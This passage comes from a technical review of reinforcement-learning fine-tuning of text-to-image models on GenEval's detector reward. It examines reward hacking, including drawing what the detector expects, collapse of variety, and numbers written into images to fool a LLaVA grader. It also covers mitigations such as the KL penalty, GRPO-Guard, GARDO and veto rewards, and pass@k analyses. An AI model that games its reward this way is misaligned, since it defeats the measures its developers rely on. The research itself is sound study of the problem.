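DiffusionNFT's rise from 24% to 98% looks much larger than Flow-GRPO's, although both start from the same base model. Image models normally use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference. Zheng and colleagues switched it off, which lowered the base model's score from 63% to 24%, so much of the rise probably makes up for the missing guidance. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, also trained without guidance, but their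 reward was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The GenEval score rose from 28% to 60%, even though they didn't train on the detector's scores.

All the scores in the table come from models trained on GenEval's reward, so the same detector supplied both their training reward and their scores. By the score formula, a score can't exceed the higher of the grader's two pass rates, a for matching images and b for non-matching ones. A score of 95% therefore requires the grader to pass at least 95% of either the matching or the non-matching images. For models without this training, the estimated pass rates were 78% and 79% for matching images and far lower for non-matching ones. Unless these estimates are badly off for the official prompts, training must have made correct images easier for the detector to accept, whatever else it taught the model.

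The closest comparison with the central case is a run in which Savani and colleagues also trained with guidance switched on. They used the same base model and prompts from GenEval, but the reward was again PickScore. Flow-GRPO reached 68% on GenEval, and their own version, which rewards each step separately, reached 71%. Counting rose from 50% to 64% with Flow-GRPO and 70% with their version, a gain that is hard to attribute to exploiting the detector because the detector wasn't used in training. Position stayed at 24% with Flow-GRPO and reached 29% with their version. So the algorithm alone does not produce the jump in position, which depends on a reward that checks where the objects are. PickScore probably depends little on which side of the bear the bench is on, so its failure to teach position doesn't show that training on the detector's scores taught the model to exploit the detector.

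## What exploiting the detector looks like, and what limits it

The version that Liu and colleagues trained without the KL penalty is the best place to look for exploitation, because only the detector's scores guided its training.

### The same score with worse images

To check for side effects, Liu and colleagues generated images for DrawBench, a set of much more varied prompts, and scored them on five automatic measures. DeQA rates technical quality, which is reduced by flaws such as noise and damaged texture. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive people find an image, and the other three are models of human preference.

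| Measure | Base model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

The version without the penalty is worse than the base model on all five quality and preference measures. The GenEval score doesn't measure this damage, and the damage doesn't show that the detector accepted wrong images. It also extends beyond benches and bears, since most DrawBench prompts look nothing like the training prompts.

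### Drawing what the detector expects

On GenEval's own prompts, the two versions score almost the same overall but differ considerably on individual prompts. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images per prompt with each version and found that their scores differed by more than ten percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts. The version without the penalty did better on 62 of these and worse on 55. The table shows how many of the 32 images passed the strict rule for some of the most informative prompts.

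| Prompt | Base model | With KL penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| an orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| a black teddy bear | 31 | 32 | 24 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a tie right of a baseball bat | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| a black kite and a green bear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The purple bear is the clearest case of a model adopting the detector's labels. The version with the penalty still draws a toy, and only the version without it switches to an animal. When Zhang and Liu rescored the toy images using the label "teddy bear" instead of "bear", every sampled image passed. Only the label had made them fail, so for anyone who accepts a toy as a bear, the gain is entirely from fewer false rejections.

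The test prompts were not in the training set, so the change must have come from other prompts, perhaps other bears in unlikely colours. The same change may also explain why, without the penalty, the model fails a quarter of the time on "a black teddy bear", which the base model almost always got right. It may have started to draw some of its toy bears as animals, but Zhang and Liu don't say what the failures look like.

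"A brown orange" is a different kind of case, despite the resemblance. The base model draws an orange-coloured orange, which the grader correctly fails. Without the penalty, the model draws a dried, brown slice. Anyone who accepts the slice as an orange should count this as a real gain, even though it came from the same pressure.

However, training doesn't always find the meaning that the detector recognizes. In COCO's classes, a kite is the toy on a string, but a black kite is also a bird of prey, and all three models draw the bird. If none of a model's attempts contains a toy kite, the reward has nothing to reinforce.

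These cases are striking but contribute little to the score. Four prompts each had three or fewer successes with the penalty and at least 25 without it. Together they add about 0.6 points to the average over all prompts. The gains and losses on the other prompts cancel out.

But every image also takes on the same pale background, and images of the same prompt become nearly identical. For a prompt like "a cow and a horse", a modest success rate can fall to almost zero, because the model repeats nearly the same composition every time and that composition may be wrong. Without the penalty, ten prompts fell more than ten points below the base model, compared with one with the penalty.

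### One layout per prompt

The KL penalty reduces this convergence but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and Liu measured variety with DINOv2, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. With the penalty in place, variety fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. It fell on all six tasks, and most on position, from 0.39 to 0.22. Among correct images only, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24.

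They attribute the fall in variety to how the update works. The starting noise stays as random as before, but the network determines which image each noise pattern becomes. When an update makes a successful path more likely, it also shifts the paths from similar noise patterns towards the same image. If so, any training of this kind would reduce variety somewhat, whatever the reward.

The model converges on layouts that also suit the detector, with the objects apart on a plain background. Zhang and Liu describe these layouts from sample images and did not count how often they occur. Such layouts could raise the score by making false rejections rarer. On position prompts, they could also raise it because moving the objects apart is part of the skill, since a dog wearing a tie isn't to the right of the tie.

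Single-object prompts have no arrangement to learn and never occurred in training, yet variety among correct images still fell on them, from 0.30 to 0.24. So the convergence can't be merely a side effect of learning where to place objects. The loss of variety is damage that GenEval doesn't measure, because it scores each image separately and would give full marks to four copies of one correct image.

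In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked at when during generation a model trained without the penalty goes wrong, by having it predict the finished image at each step. In the early, noisy steps, the predictions contained little more than the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, with no surroundings. The layout seemed to be fixed too soon. In the late steps, the model no longer refined details as the base model does, and it left noise in the final image. The sparse scenes and the poor quality therefore seem to be separate faults that arise at different stages.

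### Deformed objects

Hong and colleagues used a different detector, Grounding DINO, to reward a different kind of model. Their model, Janus-Pro, builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Over about 3,000 training steps, the detector's score rose while DeQA, Aesthetic Score and HPS (another model of human preference) fell. Scenes became simpler and centred on the requested objects, which fits the pattern in Stable Diffusion.

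The images also contained misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Similar faults appeared under all four rewards that Hong and colleagues tried, including HPS, which doesn't use a detector. So the detector probably didn't cause the faults, but its reward discouraged them only weakly. When the detector gave paired clean and defective images different scores, the clean image scored higher 46 times and the defective one 13 times.

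Whether accepting a faulty object is an error depends on how bad the fault is. A racket with a bent frame is still a racket, so accepting it is correct, but the score doesn't reflect the damage. Most people would call it a false acceptance if the detector passed a man with a bear's head when the prompt asked for a bear. Hong and colleagues did not count how many of the deformed objects people would reject, so their results don't show how much false acceptances raised the score.

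Although other quality measures fell, training with Grounding DINO improved some scores on WISE, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o marks the images. The smaller Janus-Pro model's realism rose from 0.36 to 0.41 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.29. The larger model's consistency rose by only 0.01, and its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.52.

### Writing the number into the picture

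*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports an older, undisputed case of false acceptance. The team trained an image model on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with rewards from LLaVA, a model that takes in images and answers in text. The image model learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of learning to count. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA treated as evidence that there were six.

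Written labels in an image can't fool GenEval's counting rule, which counts boxes around objects. The colour check may be more exposed because it relies on CLIP, which other researchers have fooled with such labels. The word "purple" on a suitcase, for example, might help it pass as purple. This problem matters more for graders that answer questions about images, which several groups now propose as replacements for the detector. These graders may avoid some of the detector's errors but be misled by written labels.

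In the same paper, a model rewarded for images that are hard to compress eventually produced pure noise. Black and colleagues wrote that there was then no general-purpose method for preventing such outcomes.

### Did very little reward hacking occur?

Liu and colleagues claim that "very little reward hacking occurred" when they trained with the KL penalty. They mean that the reward rose without a noticeable loss of image quality or diversity.

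Their measurements support the part about quality fairly well. DeQA and Aesthetic Score fell only slightly, and all three preference models scored the trained model at least as high as the base model. But Hong and colleagues tested most of these measures on their 202 pairs, and the results show that a stable score is limited evidence of stable quality. DeQA gave the clean image the higher score in 104 pairs, about what chance would produce, and Aesthetic Score did so in only 84. A steady DeQA score is good evidence against the noise and blur that appear without the penalty, but weak evidence against extra limbs. ImageReward chose the clean image in 133 pairs. UnifiedReward chose it in 86 and the defective one in 24, with 92 ties. The rise in these two scores is better evidence, although both also depend on how well an image fits its prompt, so a better fit could hide some loss of quality.

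The claim about diversity has weaker support. Liu and colleagues judged diversity from sample images and published no measurement of it. Zhang and Liu measured a loss of about a third on GenEval prompts with the same model, and a loss of that size is hard to call negligible. Nobody has measured the loss on other kinds of prompts, where it may be smaller.

Their definition also leaves out errors in the detector's verdicts. If a score rose because the detector accepted more wrong images, but the images stayed sharp and varied, they wouldn't count it as reward hacking. DeQA and the preference models can't show whether this happened. Bhatnagar's human labels provide direct evidence, and they show slightly fewer false acceptances after training. Liu and colleagues say in their limitations discussion that hacking still occurs on certain prompts.

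### What the KL penalty can and can't do

A formula that He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to motivate their own method helps to explain why the penalty works. If training with a reward R and a penalty of weight β ran to its ideal end point, the probability of an image x would be

p_trained(x) = p_base(x) × exp(R(x) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two images with the same reward, the exponential factors are equal, so their relative frequency stays as it was in the base model. Suppose the base model draws a clear bear in 20% of images and a brown lump in 1%, and the detector gives both full marks. After ideal training, both are more common, but clear bears still outnumber lumps by 20 to 1. Without the penalty nothing fixes this ratio, and it can drift either way.

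The penalty makes it harder for a model to learn tricks that the base model rarely or never produces, but it doesn't correct the detector's errors. The lump's probability grows by the same factor as the bear's, because the formula uses only the base model's probabilities and the reward, whether or not that reward is right. The penalty also holds back good changes. It kept the purple bear a toy, which many people would have accepted anyway, and it kept the orange that should have been brown its usual color, which was a real failure.

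The variety of Zhang and Liu's correct images fell by more than a quarter during training. These are exactly the images that earn full marks, and under the formula they should stay as varied as before because their relative frequencies don't change. Zhang and Liu's account of how updates pull similar noise patterns towards one image would explain the difference.

The penalty also slows training. Liu and colleagues compared the learning curves and found that, with enough extra training, the version with the penalty reached the same reward as the version without it and kept its image quality. The penalty therefore doesn't protect quality merely by making the model learn less before training stops.

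### Repairing the limit on each update

Flow-GRPO already has another brake, the clip function, which is supposed to stop any step of an image from gaining too much probability in one round. Wang and colleagues found that it doesn't work for above-average images. Let d be the difference between the old and new centres of a step, and z the random noise that the model drew for it. The ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one then satisfies

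log ρ = −|d|² / (2σ²Δt) − (d · z) / (σ√Δt)

The second term averages out to zero because z is random. The first is always negative once the network has changed, because the steps came from the old network and the new one assigns them lower probability on average. The ratios are therefore too low. Wang and colleagues found that no step reached the upper limit of 1 + ε, so the clip function never restrained the reinforcement of above-average images. The lower limit did take effect, but only in the last step they recorded.

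GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and multiplies the result by σ√Δt, which leaves log ρ = −d · z. This is centred on zero, and both limits apply about equally often. A second correction makes the influence of the steps more even. In Flow-GRPO, the size of the update differs by a factor of about 20 between steps, and GRPO-Guard reduces this to about 2.5.

To measure image quality, Wang and colleagues combined HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into one score, set to 1.00 for the base model. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's reward for 1,860 steps without a KL penalty. Ordinary Flow-GRPO reached 94% on GenEval with a quality score of 0.84. GRPO-Guard reached 95% with 0.89, so it prevented about a third of the quality loss. It also preserved more of the model's ability to write words in images, with 71% accuracy against 59%. With FLUX.1-dev and a related training method,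 the quality score was 1.02 with GRPO-Guard and 0.88 without it, but the GenEval scores were only about 80%. Human raters compared 100 pairs of images per task and preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality on both the GenEval task and the text task.

For the central model, the KL penalty seems to protect quality better than GRPO-Guard does. Liu and colleagues' version with the penalty scored above the base model on ImageReward and UnifiedReward, while GRPO-Guard's scored below it, though the two groups used different prompts. The methods can also be combined. In the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues report that adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed training considerably on the text task, and that GRPO-Guard with the penalty gave better images than Flow-GRPO with it. They don't report this combination for GenEval.

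GRPO-Guard limits how fast a model moves towards high-scoring images but doesn't change which images score highly. Wang and colleagues write that it can't fully remove hacking that comes from flaws in the reward itself.

### Penalizing only the suspicious images

GARDO (He et al.) uses a KL penalty, but only on the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy, because penalizing an image that deserves its high reward only slows learning.

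To find these, it compares the training reward with two other models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Under each of the three, it calculates the share of the other images in the batch that a given image beats. The suspicion score is the share under the training reward minus the average share under the other two. In an invented example, an image of a bench and a bear beats 80% of the batch on the detector's reward, but only 10% on Aesthetic Score and 20% on ImageReward. The suspicion score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the penalty would probably apply. If the other two shares were 70% and 60%, the score would be 0.15 and the image would most likely not be penalized.

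GARDO also periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty doesn't hold back a model that has improved. To preserve variety, it increases the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group, but never by enough to turn a negative advantage positive.

He et al. demonstrate the problem on a toy task in which a tiny network must find several separate regions of high reward. With a strong penalty, the reward hardly rose, and with a weak one, the network collapsed onto a few of the regions. The full method found all of them. For image models, they report that GARDO reduces hacking and increases variety without slowing training.

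This protects against the detector's mistakes only if the other two models' scores reflect them. ImageReward's might, since it takes the prompt into account. Aesthetic Score measures only whether an image is attractive, so it could pass an attractive picture with five giraffes instead of four and flag a plain but correct one. Even a flagged image keeps its reward, and the penalty only discourages the model from moving towards it. Replacing the base model with newer copies also has a risk, because slow enough drift becomes part of the new reference.

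### Rewards that look for particular faults

The remaining methods add information about the image that the detector doesn't supply. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that answers questions about images. They ask it whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They improved the question using about 200 labelled images and an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrites it based on the wrong answers and keeps the versions that work best. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, more than any of the eight existing rewards they tested.

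Adding it to the Grounding DINO reward raised realism on WISE from 0.41 to 0.56 for the smaller Janus-Pro model and from 0.52 to 0.63 for the larger one. Consistency with the prompt rose by about 0.02 and less than 0.01, respectively, so the main effect is on image quality. It could also reduce false acceptances of objects too deformed for people to recognise, but it wouldn't prevent those caused by a well-drawn extra object, such as a fifth giraffe.

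In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) target faults they have already seen a model exploit. They trained FLUX.2-dev on prompts from real users, and their main reward is a model of human preference rather than an object detector. They examined 205 failures of their first trained model and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. They then used a model that answers questions about images to check for both. It can detect garbled text from a single image, but to detect a drift in style it has to compare each image with one that the base model made for the same prompt.

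The result of the check works as a veto. Let z be the preference reward, measured from the batch average, and let v be 1 if the check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

z − v × max(z, 0)

If an image has garbled text, a reward of 1.3 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.4 stays the same. An image without faults earns nothing extra, because a bonus for passing the check would give the model a new target to exploit. The results support this. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's image to the base model's on 63.5% of prompts with the veto, and on 52.6% when passing the check earned a bonus.

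However, the veto did not improve on the 64.2% win rate of the first model, which was trained without any checks. It did change the reasons for winning. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it, while faithfulness to the prompt accounted for 16% with it and 9% without it. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the best win rate, 66.0%.

The veto is the easiest of these methods to adapt to errors in the detector's verdict. If people found that a model was earning rewards for brown lumps, a second model could check whether the animal is recognisable as a bear, and a failed check would cancel the reward. Someone would have to notice the lumps first, and the second model could also make mistakes. Ban and colleagues did not try this with an object detector.

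A veto can't help with false rejections, however, because it only takes rewards away. The purple toy would still get no reward for being a bear. The KL penalty, GRPO-Guard and GARDO don't change that, and ArtifactReward would reward the toy only for being well drawn. The grader itself has to be fixed, which for this prompt would only mean counting a teddy bear as a bear.

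## Comparing the trained model with the base model's own samples

Fixing the grader would not show how much of a gain the base model could already have produced. Giving the base model several tries at each prompt is one way to find out. If its third picture of a cow and a horse is correct, it could already draw that scene, and training may only have made such pictures more common.

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that the grader passes at least one of k samples for a prompt. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate. To estimate it for larger k, researchers generate n images, count the m correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k images would contain no correct one. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

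pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 5 of 32 images are correct. Pass@1 is 5/32, or about 0.16. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose 8 of the 32 images, and 2,220,075 of them contain only wrong images, so pass@8 is 1 − 0.21, or about 0.79. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeats of the experiment. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 5/32)^8, gives 0.74 and tends to be too low.

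A task's pass@k is the average over its prompts, so the task's overall success rate isn't enough to calculate it. On GenEval's position prompts, 16% of the base model's images pass the strict rule, which requires the exact number of each object. If every prompt had that success rate, 32 tries would almost always include a correct image. But the base model solves only 69% of the prompts in 32 tries, because its successes are concentrated on some prompts and very rare on others.

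### How many base images one trained image is worth

Let k* be the smallest k at which the base model's pass@k reaches the trained model's pass@1. If k* is 8, someone who generates eight images with the base model and can always spot a correct one does at least as well as someone who generates one image with the trained model.

Zhang and Liu use k*, the number of base-model images needed to match one image from the trained model, to classify each task. They call a task sharpened if k* is at most 32 and pass@32 rises by no more than two percentage points, unlocked if k* is above 32, and mixed otherwise. A single prompt counts as unlocked only if the base model failed in all 32 tries, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to 9%.

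They generated 32 images per model for each of the 553 official prompts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the model that Liu and colleagues trained and released. Both models started from the same 32 noise patterns and used a deterministic sampler. The table shows the results under the strict rule. The last column gives the number of prompts that the base model never solved and how many of those the trained model solved at least once.

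| Task | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Trained pass@1 | Trained pass@32 | k* | Unsolved prompts now solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 | none to solve |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 | 1 of 1 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | over 32 | 31 of 31 |
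| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 | 9 of 10 |
| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 31 | 43 of 47 |

Training made the model more reliable on single objects, two objects, counting and colours, but most of this gain was already available from the base model's own samples. On these tasks, one image from the trained model is about as likely to pass as at least one of 4 to 10 images from the base model. Pass@32 hardly changed, but it had little room to rise because the base model already solved 347 of the 353 prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to count.

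Attribute binding is mixed. One image from the trained model is as likely to succeed as at least one of eight from the base model, which fits sharpening, but pass@32 also rises by eight points. The trained model solves nine of the ten prompts the base model never solved, though its average success rate on the ten is only 24%. Six of those ten had failed only because of extra objects, which the official scoring rule allows, so under that rule attribute binding counts as sharpened. Position is unlocked under both rules.

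The benchmark-wide k* of 31 is misleading because no single task has a value near 31. Five tasks need 10 or fewer images from the base model, and the position task needs more than anyone has sampled.

### Position prompts

Zhang and Liu drew 128 images from the base model for each position prompt to see whether it would match the trained model. Its pass@k reached 81% at 64 tries and 89% at 128, still below the 94% that the trained model gets on its first try. Pass@k was still rising by about eight points per doubling, so a few hundred tries might be enough to reach 94%.

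The base model failed 31 position prompts in all of its first 32 tries. These are ordinary requests, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", and the trained model solves them 93% of the time. With 128 tries, the base model solved 20 of the 31, but none of them more than 7 times. The trained model succeeds 92% of the time on the 11 that remained unsolved. Giving the base model more tries therefore reduces the number of prompts that count as unlocked, but the success rate still rises greatly on a prompt that goes from 1 success in 128 tries to 30 in 32.

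The detector's output also shows that the base model could often draw the objects for the 31 hard prompts but almost always arranged them differently from the request. It drew each object exactly once in 28% of the 128 images, and only 5% of those had the requested arrangement. That share was 48% on the other 69 position prompts. For the trained model, it is 98% on both groups.

Zhang and Liu give the most weight to a different comparison. If training only made existing successes more frequent, prompts where the base model did poorly should still lag afterwards. The table groups prompts by how often the base model succeeded in 32 tries and shows the trained model's success rate for each group.

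| Base successes | 0 | 1–2 | 3–8 | 9–16 | 17–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 93% | 91% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Other five tasks | 31% | 44% | 82% | 93% | 97% |

The result depends heavily on the starting point for the other tasks but hardly at all for position. This is good evidence that something other than ordinary sharpening happened, but the two rows aren't perfectly comparable. The unsolved prompts in the second row mostly request unusual colours, such as "a brown oven and a purple train", and may be hard for other reasons.

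Bhatnagar repeated the comparison on 398 new prompts, counting an image as correct only if two other graders both passed it. Overall, the base model needed 7.5 images per prompt to produce a correct one as often as the trained model did with one. Without the position prompts it needed 3.9, and on position prompts alone 32 were not enough. The difference between position prompts and the rest therefore doesn't depend on the detector that supplied the reward. People who looked through the base images found the same difference. On position prompts, they found a correct image among eight base images for 52% of the prompts, while a single trained image was correct for 92%.

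Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one of the models solved in up to 128 tries, with a person checking the decisive images. The trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3. The base model then got 1,024 tries at each of the 20 and solved ten of them. Eight of the other ten combine a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

### Selecting instead of training

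For a sharpened task, the alternative to training is to generate several images with the base model and keep the best one. Zhang and Liu estimated how much of the gain this would recover if the detector picked the image. For each prompt, they counted the base model's pass@k only up to the trained model's success rate, so that a surplus on an easy prompt couldn't make up for a shortfall on a hard one.

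For "a cow and a horse", the base model succeeded in 9 of 32 tries, which gives a pass@8 of 95%. The trained model succeeds 94% of the time, so picking the best of eight base-model samples recovers the whole gain. For "a cup left of an umbrella", the base model had no successes in 32 tries, so picking from its samples recovers nothing.

| Share of the gain recovered | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Best of 32 |
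|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 12% | 26% | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| Other five tasks | 46% | 76% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| All prompts | 34% | 59% | 73% | 81% | 85% |

The best of eight base-model images recovers 41% of the gain on position and 90% of the gain on everything else. Position accounts for about 35% of the total gain, so most of the rise in the benchmark score was available without training, by generating eight images and running the detector on each.

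These figures depend on the picker never making a mistake, which is true only because the same detector picks the image and then grades it. Bhatnagar tested the more realistic case, in which one program picks and another grades. On 258 harder prompts built from the detector's own object classes, 27% of single base images were correct, compared with 55% of single trained images. When GenEval's reward picked the best of 16 base images, 43% of its picks were correct. An off-the-shelf model that answers questions about images did slightly better, with 46%. A perfect picker would have reached 67%, so the pickers often missed a correct image among the 16.

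Selection also takes extra computation for every prompt. Generating 16 images and choosing the best took 28.7 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, while generating one image with the trained model took 1.75 seconds. Someone with few prompts may still prefer selection, because training the model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code.

### Why one training run might do both

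Zhang and Liu explain sharpening by what happens within a single prompt. The model learns nothing about layout from a group of images unless at least one has the requested arrangement, and it can't search more widely for one because the training settings fix the amount of random noise at each step. Training on one prompt should therefore make rare successes frequent, but it shouldn't help if the model never produces the requested arrangement.

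Their explanation of unlocking is that all prompts share the same weights. Let g be the change in weights that makes good images for one prompt more likely, and g′ the corresponding change for a second prompt. After a small update of size η for the first prompt, the log-probability of a good image for the second changes by about

η × (g · g′)

If the model fails on both prompts for the same reason, such as giving little weight to the word "left", the two changes point in similar directions and their product is positive. Results on the second prompt then improve even if none of its own images succeeded.

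By this account, unlocking requires that many prompts fail for a common reason, that the model succeed on some of them, and that training include enough of them. Position meets all three requirements, since 16% of the base model's images succeed and position prompts make up 41% of the training prompts. "A purple bear" fails the first requirement because the model treats the bear as a toy, and learning to put cups beside umbrellas doesn't correct that.

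One experiment that required no new training fits this account. Zhang and Liu scaled down the adapter that training had added to the base model. At half strength, pass@1 on position was 59%, well below the final 94%, but pass@16 had already risen from 60% to 96%. On the four sharpened tasks, pass@16 moved by at most five points at any strength. Changing the weights along a single direction was thus enough to get a correct layout within 16 samples on nearly every position prompt. The fact that pass@16 rose before pass@1 is less informative, because this always happens when a low success rate improves.

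Bhatnagar's results also count against reweighting as the full explanation. Under the ideal KL-penalty formula, with a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt:

p_trained / (1 − p_trained) = exp(1/β) × p_base / (1 − p_base)

Bhatnagar estimated from the data that this common factor was about six. A factor of six predicts that 61.5% of the trained model's images would be correct, but 68.0% were, and the factor varied between prompts by far more than chance would explain. Zhang and Liu's position prompts depart from the formula even more clearly. The odds of success rose roughly 200-fold on prompts where the base model had succeeded once or twice, and roughly 30-fold where it had succeeded 9 to 16 times.

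Neither result proves that the gain came from other prompts. The real reward gives partial credit, the penalty applies at every step instead of to the finished image, and training stops before the ideal end point. Zhang and Liu tested their explanation only through its predictions. They also point out that position differs from the sharpened tasks in three ways: the failures have a common cause, the training set has more position prompts, and the base model left more room to improve. No one can tell from the released model which of these differences mattered, and Zhang and Liu's own smaller training runs, which kept some objects out of training, address only part of the question.

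### What these comparisons can't settle

Zhang and Liu studied one base model and one training algorithm. Bhatnagar's results suggest that the pattern is more general. For FLUX.1-dev, a different base model trained with the same algorithm, the best of 16 images from the base model scored 29 points lower than a single image from the trained model on position prompts, and 3 points lower on the rest. Automatic graders produced these scores, and no humans checked them.

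The more serious limit is that Zhang and Liu judged every image with the detector that had supplied the reward. Sampling more images doesn't correct the detector's errors. If it rejects the base model's usual way of drawing a scene, as it does with the purple toy bear, all of those images count as failures. If training then leads the model to draw the scene in a way the detector accepts, the prompt looks unlocked even though the base model could already draw the scene.

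This is unlikely to be the full explanation for most of the 31 position prompts. Nineteen of them ask for "left of" or "right of", and people and the detector have less room to disagree about those than about a book lying on a laptop. The detector could still have missed an object in some of the images it failed, and objects being easier to see probably explains part of the gain.

False acceptances distort pass@k in the other direction, and their effect grows with k. Suppose the base model can't draw a scene, but the detector wrongly passes 1% of its images. The chance of at least one pass in 128 tries is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%, so the prompt would probably count as solved. Bhatnagar found that this had happened for 3 of the 20 prompts that only the trained model solved. The automatic graders had passed a base model image within 128 tries, but a person found that the image was wrong.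 The base model's 89% on position may therefore be too high, which would make the trained model's advantage larger than it looks.

Unlocking, as counted by the detector, rules out the simplest alternative to a new skill, which is that training only made the base model's accepted images more common. But it doesn't yet prove a new skill, because the detector's verdicts need support from other graders and from people.

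### Tuning the base model's sampling settings

The comparison also depends on how well someone has set up the base model. The most important setting is the guidance scale, w, which controls how strongly the sampler exaggerates the prompt's effect. If v_prompt and v_empty are the network's predictions with and without the prompt, the sampler follows

v = v_empty + w × (v_prompt − v_empty)

Setting w = 1 adds no exaggeration. If raising w improved the score as much as training did, we would have little reason to think that training had taught the model anything.

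Like Zheng and colleagues, *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a much lower score without guidance. With guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score rose from 37% to 66%, and its position score rose from 10% to 23%. These figures are rough, since each task score seems to be based on only about 30 images. But Zhang and Liu already used a guidance scale of 4.5 for both models, so the remaining question is whether a different scale would have helped the base model much more.

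Bhatnagar tried four scales on 87 prompts set aside for tuning:

| Guidance scale | Single image correct | Best of 16, realistic picker | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 42% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 4.5 | 44% | 57% | 77% |
| 7 | 45% | 58% | 76% |

Raising the guidance scale from 4.5 to 7 gained less than two points. Above 2.5, stronger guidance seems to work like mild sharpening, with more correct images on the first try and a slightly lower pass@32, a drop of about two prompts. The scale made almost no difference to the main comparison. One trained image was worth 7.2 base images at a scale of 4.5 and 7.5 at a scale of 7.

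An older model, Stable Diffusion XL, gained a little more. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), its GenEval score rose from 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 59.6% at about 14, then fell to 56.5% at 16. Its position score stayed between 9% and 16% at every scale. The paper also compared each of eight proposed improvements to ordinary guidance with ordinary guidance at an equivalent strength. Five scored lower on GenEval than ordinary guidance did. Very strong guidance can also oversaturate the colours, which GenEval doesn't penalise.

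Other changes to sampling can do more. As Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX generate an image, the unfinished image feeds back into the network's internal representation of the prompt. In *Images Talk Back*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that this feedback can preserve mistakes. If the early image contains an apple but no orange, the feedback can make it harder for the orange to appear later. Weakening the feedback during the first fifth of the steps, without any training, raised FLUX's GenEval score from 67% to 75%, with counting rising from 65% to 82% and position from 19% to 30%. The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the overall score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% and position from 21.5% to 22.5%.

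The starting score of 68.9% is well above the 63% that Liu and colleagues reported for the same base model, but stronger guidance probably explains little of the difference. The reward code used in training passes images to the detector with the red and blue channels swapped. Bhatnagar scored the same images from each model with the swap and with GenEval's official code. The base model scored 65.1% with the swap and 68.0% with the official code, while the trained model scored 93.3% and 93.5%, respectively. Correcting the swap therefore reduces the measured gain from about 28 points to about 25.

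None of these settings raises Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's position score close to the trained model's. Training also seems to act at a different stage from guidance. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts with large gains and had one model start each image and the other finish it. On these prompts, most of the effect of training came from the earliest steps, when the layout takes shape. When the trained model handled only the first 8 of 40 steps, 89% of its advantage remained, compared with 30% when it handled only the last 32. Applying guidance only in the first 8 steps kept 36% of guidance's benefit.

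## Transfer tests

In a transfer test, researchers change something between training and testing and see how much of the gain remains. The more they change, the more explanations they can rule out if the gain remains.

| What changes | A success counts against | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, but not templates | memorised answers to particular prompts | memorised prompts |
| Object classes | skills or tricks tied to particular objects | a gain limited to practised objects |
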